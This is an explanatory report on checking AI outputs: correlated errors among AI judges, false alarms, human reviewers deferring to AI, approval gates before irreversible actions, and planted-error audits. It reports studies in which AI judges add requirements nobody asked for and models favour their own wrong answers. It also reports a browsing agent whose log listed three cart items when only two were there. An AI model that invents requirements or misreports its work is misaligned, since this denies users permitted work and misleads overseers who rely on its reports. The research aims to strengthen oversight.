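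The checker's errors on different attempts are also correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker's errors on eight answers a small model gave to the same question. The correlation was 0.53, so the eight results carried only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was high for answers with a complex structure, such as fractions and intervals, and close to zero when only the formatting differed.

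Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and calculated how many independent judges they were worth:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 2.6.

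The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the models chose the better of two answers. In a similar test with ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 3.5 effective votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

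The choice of models still matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though each check started in a fresh context and the prompt did not reveal who had written the answer. A fresh context alone therefore doesn't remove this tendency. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context shares fewer errors with the generator, but they have not tested this.

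Recent models' errors may overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. How close these errors are to being independent depends on how often the models were wrong. If two checkers each err on 30% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 18% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. If they each err on 10%, that share is about 5%.

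Giving a checker a different source of evidence may help more than using a different model. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned this evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. A checker that reads it might find an error that rechecking the final answer would miss.

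Automatic tests can also fail for the same reason as the work they check. Anand and Singh consider a cheap test that depends on the same tool as the agent. Suppose the test costs $0.10 and catches 80% of errors when the tool works but only 20% when it is broken, while an independent reviewer costs $1 and always catches 80%. If a wrong output costs $50 and 6% of inputs are wrong, the reviewer is the better choice under their cost rule once the probability that the tool is broken exceeds about 53%.

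### False alarms that spoil good work

The models so far assume that a check never makes a correct output wrong. Real checks do, and adding more checks creates more chances for this to happen. The next table uses the earlier example of ten stages with 5% new errors and 80% catch rates, but each check now also makes some correct outputs wrong.

| Correct outputs spoiled by each check | Wrong final outputs, checks at every handover | Wrong final outputs, one final check |
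|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| 4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the eight extra checks have no benefit, and at 10% they do harm. Early checks are especially sensitive to false alarms because most of the outputs they examine are correct. After the first stage, where 5% of outputs are wrong, a check does more harm than good if it spoils more than 4.2% of the correct ones. At the end of an unchecked pipeline, where 40% are wrong, the threshold is 54%.

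Language models raise false alarms partly by adding requirements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, they sometimes flagged work for lacking particular wording or extra reasoning that nobody had asked for. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required.

Exact tests can be much more precise. When Singh and Pawar reviewed 266 interventions by their number-matching program, they found only one false alarm. But a correct alarm can still damage the report. In 87 of the interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, leaving a gap. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context instead of relying on it to follow a note.

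Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, run exact tests first and use a language model to check only the outputs that pass. Each check covers one level of the work, such as a single step or the final answer, and a rejection sends only that level back. In a small pilot on questions that require four linked searches, agents without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they reached a limit. Agents with checks answered eight and declined to answer the other two. Eight of the nine corrections across the pilot came from exact tests. However, the checked agents also had other controls, such as a limit on how much of each search result they kept, so the checks may not explain the whole improvement.

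### Checkers that see an earlier verdict

A second checker adds less if it knows what the first one decided. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. If the second sees the first one's approval and half the time accepts it without checking, they miss 12%. The record still contains two approvals, so a later agent may trust the result too much, as GPT-5.4 did in Shehata and Li's experiment.

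In Afoud and Wu's design, the checking model sees only the output and the requirement it must meet, not the record of how the agent produced it. This should prevent the agent's confidence or an earlier approval from influencing the verdict, but the pilot did not test that part of the design. The checker would also need the original document to catch an error such as the misread repair estimate.

If two checkers work without seeing each other's verdicts and each independently catches 80% of errors, both flag 64% of errors and exactly one flags another 32%. The system can send cases that only one checker flags to a stronger model, or to a person if there are few enough to examine each one properly.

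## Human reviewers as a step in the sequence

When a pipeline refers a doubtful case to a person, she becomes another decider in the sequence. If she is less accurate than the AI and sees its answer first, her best policy may be to copy it, in which case her review catches no errors. The weaker deciders in the earlier example followed the expert in the same way.

A human reviewer's judgement is more useful if she records it before seeing the AI's decision. Suppose the AI approves or denies insurance claims with 90% accuracy, the reviewer is 75% accurate on her own, and their errors are independent. They agree on 70% of claims, and the AI is right on 96% of those. It is right on only 75% of the claims where they disagree, so disagreement can be used to select claims for a closer look.

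### Before or after the AI's answer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results and could then revise it.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
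|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

The study was too small to establish the differences in accuracy, but the evidence that radiologists deferred to the AI is stronger. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who made their own judgment first reported 40% and 25%. The triangle itself evidently influenced the diagnoses, and more so when radiologists saw it from the start.

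People can also rely too much on their own first answer. Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, although they had initially disagreed with the AI far more often.

If the accuracies in the table are right, showing the AI's results immediately raises the reviewer's accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But if the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, her accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more than the average.

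In a randomised trial, physicians did about equally well whether they saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The 3-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. The trial doesn't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes.

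The order influenced the AI too. When it received the physician's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it saw only the case, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. A system that needs two independent opinions must therefore keep each decider from seeing the other's opinion, because an instruction to ignore it may not work.

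Other trials have directly tested the effects of wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those randomly assigned to receive suggestions with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

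Explanations don't reliably help human reviewers catch an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%.

### When independent judgements disagree

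*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person votes only when that vote can change the result. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the final decision is right 82.6% of the time and the second person is needed in 38% of cases.

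Berger and colleagues tested the design on ten sets of recorded decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. However, the researchers paired existing decisions by computer, so the result doesn't show how people would behave if they knew someone else would settle disagreements.

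The next table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | AI advises the first person | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI more often. This raised average accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time.

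The tie-breaking design corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and in about 10% of all cases the first person was wrong too, so no disagreement revealed the error. Assuming that people who initially agreed with a wrong AI never changed their minds, those who received advice corrected about 45% of its errors, and tie-breakers only 27%. If an AI error could do serious harm, a disagreement should therefore lead to a thorough investigation instead of a quick third vote. Investigating every disagreement could uncover up to 57% of the AI's errors in these data.

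The result also depends on the tie-breaker's accuracy. When the tie-breaker was among the most accurate third, the design beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, with the largest gain for the weakest first deciders. Most cases never reach the tie-breaker, so an organisation can reserve its most experienced staff for that role.

### What people miss in an agent's record

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than reviewing one diagnosis because the error may be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised or reviewed a web-browsing agent that records its steps in text and screenshots.

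In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could take over the browser at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

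The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. The full record was also available.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared prices, but not that it copied the wrong price. Showing the steps seems to increase overreliance when it makes the plan visible but the details hard to check. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People also found the list of requirements hard to interpret without the steps, and they opened the full record most often when using the list.

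The third study therefore linked the list to the full record. Participants who recognised a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display, but they were more confident in those mistakes with the new one (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The new display's green check marks may have contributed, because they marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong.

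Like an automated checker, a human reviewer needs the original evidence to catch an error that the agent's account repeats. She should probably see that evidence before the agent's summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether 278 people saw an AI summary of product reviews before or after the reviews. The summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them. The study measured opinions about products, not accuracy, and did not test showing the summary and reviews at the same time.

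Reviewers also need help finding the right evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search an agent's record for decisions a user should verify, such as deleting saved data, and link them to the evidence. Organising the record by activity improved the results in most tests. Still, no model scored above 0.52 out of 1 at identifying decisions that users later objected to in real programming sessions. Such a tool can direct reviewers' attention, but they can't assume the steps it leaves out are safe.

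### Approvals before irreversible actions

A human review, like an automated check, has to come before an irreversible action such as a payment. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people should also review actions beforehand if they are highly uncertain or likely to affect others. A reviewer who sees only a short summary at the end may miss the decisive step.

Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant requests for approval tire people and lead them to consent out of habit. If an agent makes 40 tool calls to process a claim and only the payment is irreversible, asking about every call produces 39 routine requests and one important one. They did not measure approval fatigue, but limiting requests to important actions also saves time, so the recommendation doesn't depend entirely on how strong the fatigue is.

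Public descriptions of agents seldom explain where people can intervene. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources. Forty of them clearly described how agents use tools, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints are. Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly.

The software must also enforce the reviewer's decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which blocks it. A developer can test the gate by rejecting a harmless action and checking that the agent can't carry it out.

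### Workload and the order of the queue

An AI's label can affect how closely a person looks at a case. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. This may be a sensible use of time, since normal images are often easier to read, but it leaves less time to find a cancer the AI missed.

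Faster review can have drawbacks. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they found fell by 7%. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not significantly increase how often people followed wrong AI advice, but it seemed to make the consequences worse. That experiment used a countdown, which may affect people differently from a long queue.

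These results support limiting each reviewer's workload, but they don't show what the limit should be. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants spent almost four minutes on each result and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. At that pace, one person can review about 16 results an hour. If a system sends her 60 an hour, she has only one minute for each.

The order of a queue matters if reviewers become less careful over time. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 claims, ten of which contain errors, and catches 80% of errors in the first half of the queue and 60% in the second. The reviewer would catch eight errors on average if all ten were in the first half, and six if all ten were in the second.

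| Order of claims | Errors in the first half | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest first | 8 | 7.6 |
| Random | 5 on average | 7.0 |
| Riskiest last | 2 | 6.4 |

Putting the riskiest claims first catches the most errors. Shuffling prevents one type of claimant from always getting a tired reviewer, and it lets an organisation measure whether the catch rate falls during a shift. Handling high-risk claims first and shuffling within each risk level gives some of both benefits. Fogliato's and Everett's teams both randomised the order of cases, but neither compared a shuffled queue with a sorted one. In Xie and Alanwar's batches, language models' verdicts depended on the neighbouring items. Giving human reviewers the same cases in different orders would show whether their verdicts do too.

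### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by secretly adding cases with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67 to 89%. If she also finds 24 real errors, there were probably about 30 real errors in total, and she missed about six.

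Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The system must also ensure that no one acts on a planted case, for example by paying a false claim.

Planting too many errors can change the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure. The readers in the breast-screening experiment saw an unusually high share of cancers. Without AI, they found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised markedly more false alarms. They also worked under different conditions, so the high share of cancers may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reviewer who expects frequent errors will probably look harder, so planted errors should be rare enough to keep the queue realistic.

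### Cost and delay

The main objection to these designs is that they take time. Recording a first judgement seems to add little time. It made no clear difference to the time per image in Fogliato and colleagues' study. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added 57 seconds to cases that took about 11 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. In an analysis that excluded the six physicians who had departed from the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

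Adding a second reviewer costs more. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second reviewer had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If she decides a third of cases and accuracy rises by 4.45 percentage points, adding her saves money when a wrong decision costs more than about 7.5 times as much as a review, or about $45 at $6 per review. In an emergency, delay can matter more than money, because waiting for a second person may do more harm than acting on an uncertain answer.

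AI can also free up some of the time needed for careful review. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

Making first judgements without AI may also help reviewers keep the ability to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which the share of examinations that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had begun using AI routinely. The doctors may have lost skill, but other changes over the same period could also explain the fall.

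### Perceived fairness and the legal duty

People affected by a decision may prefer a different order from the one that catches the most errors. *Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) reports three online experiments about investments, consumer recommendations and promotions at work. Participants found the process fairer and more satisfying when the AI acted before the person, especially if the outcome was unfavourable or the AI seemed less capable. The experiments measured perceptions, so they do not show which order is more accurate.

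Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

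The article does not prescribe whether the person or the AI should judge first. Awareness alone may not be enough, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations can find the date that applies to their systems in the current consolidated text of the Act.
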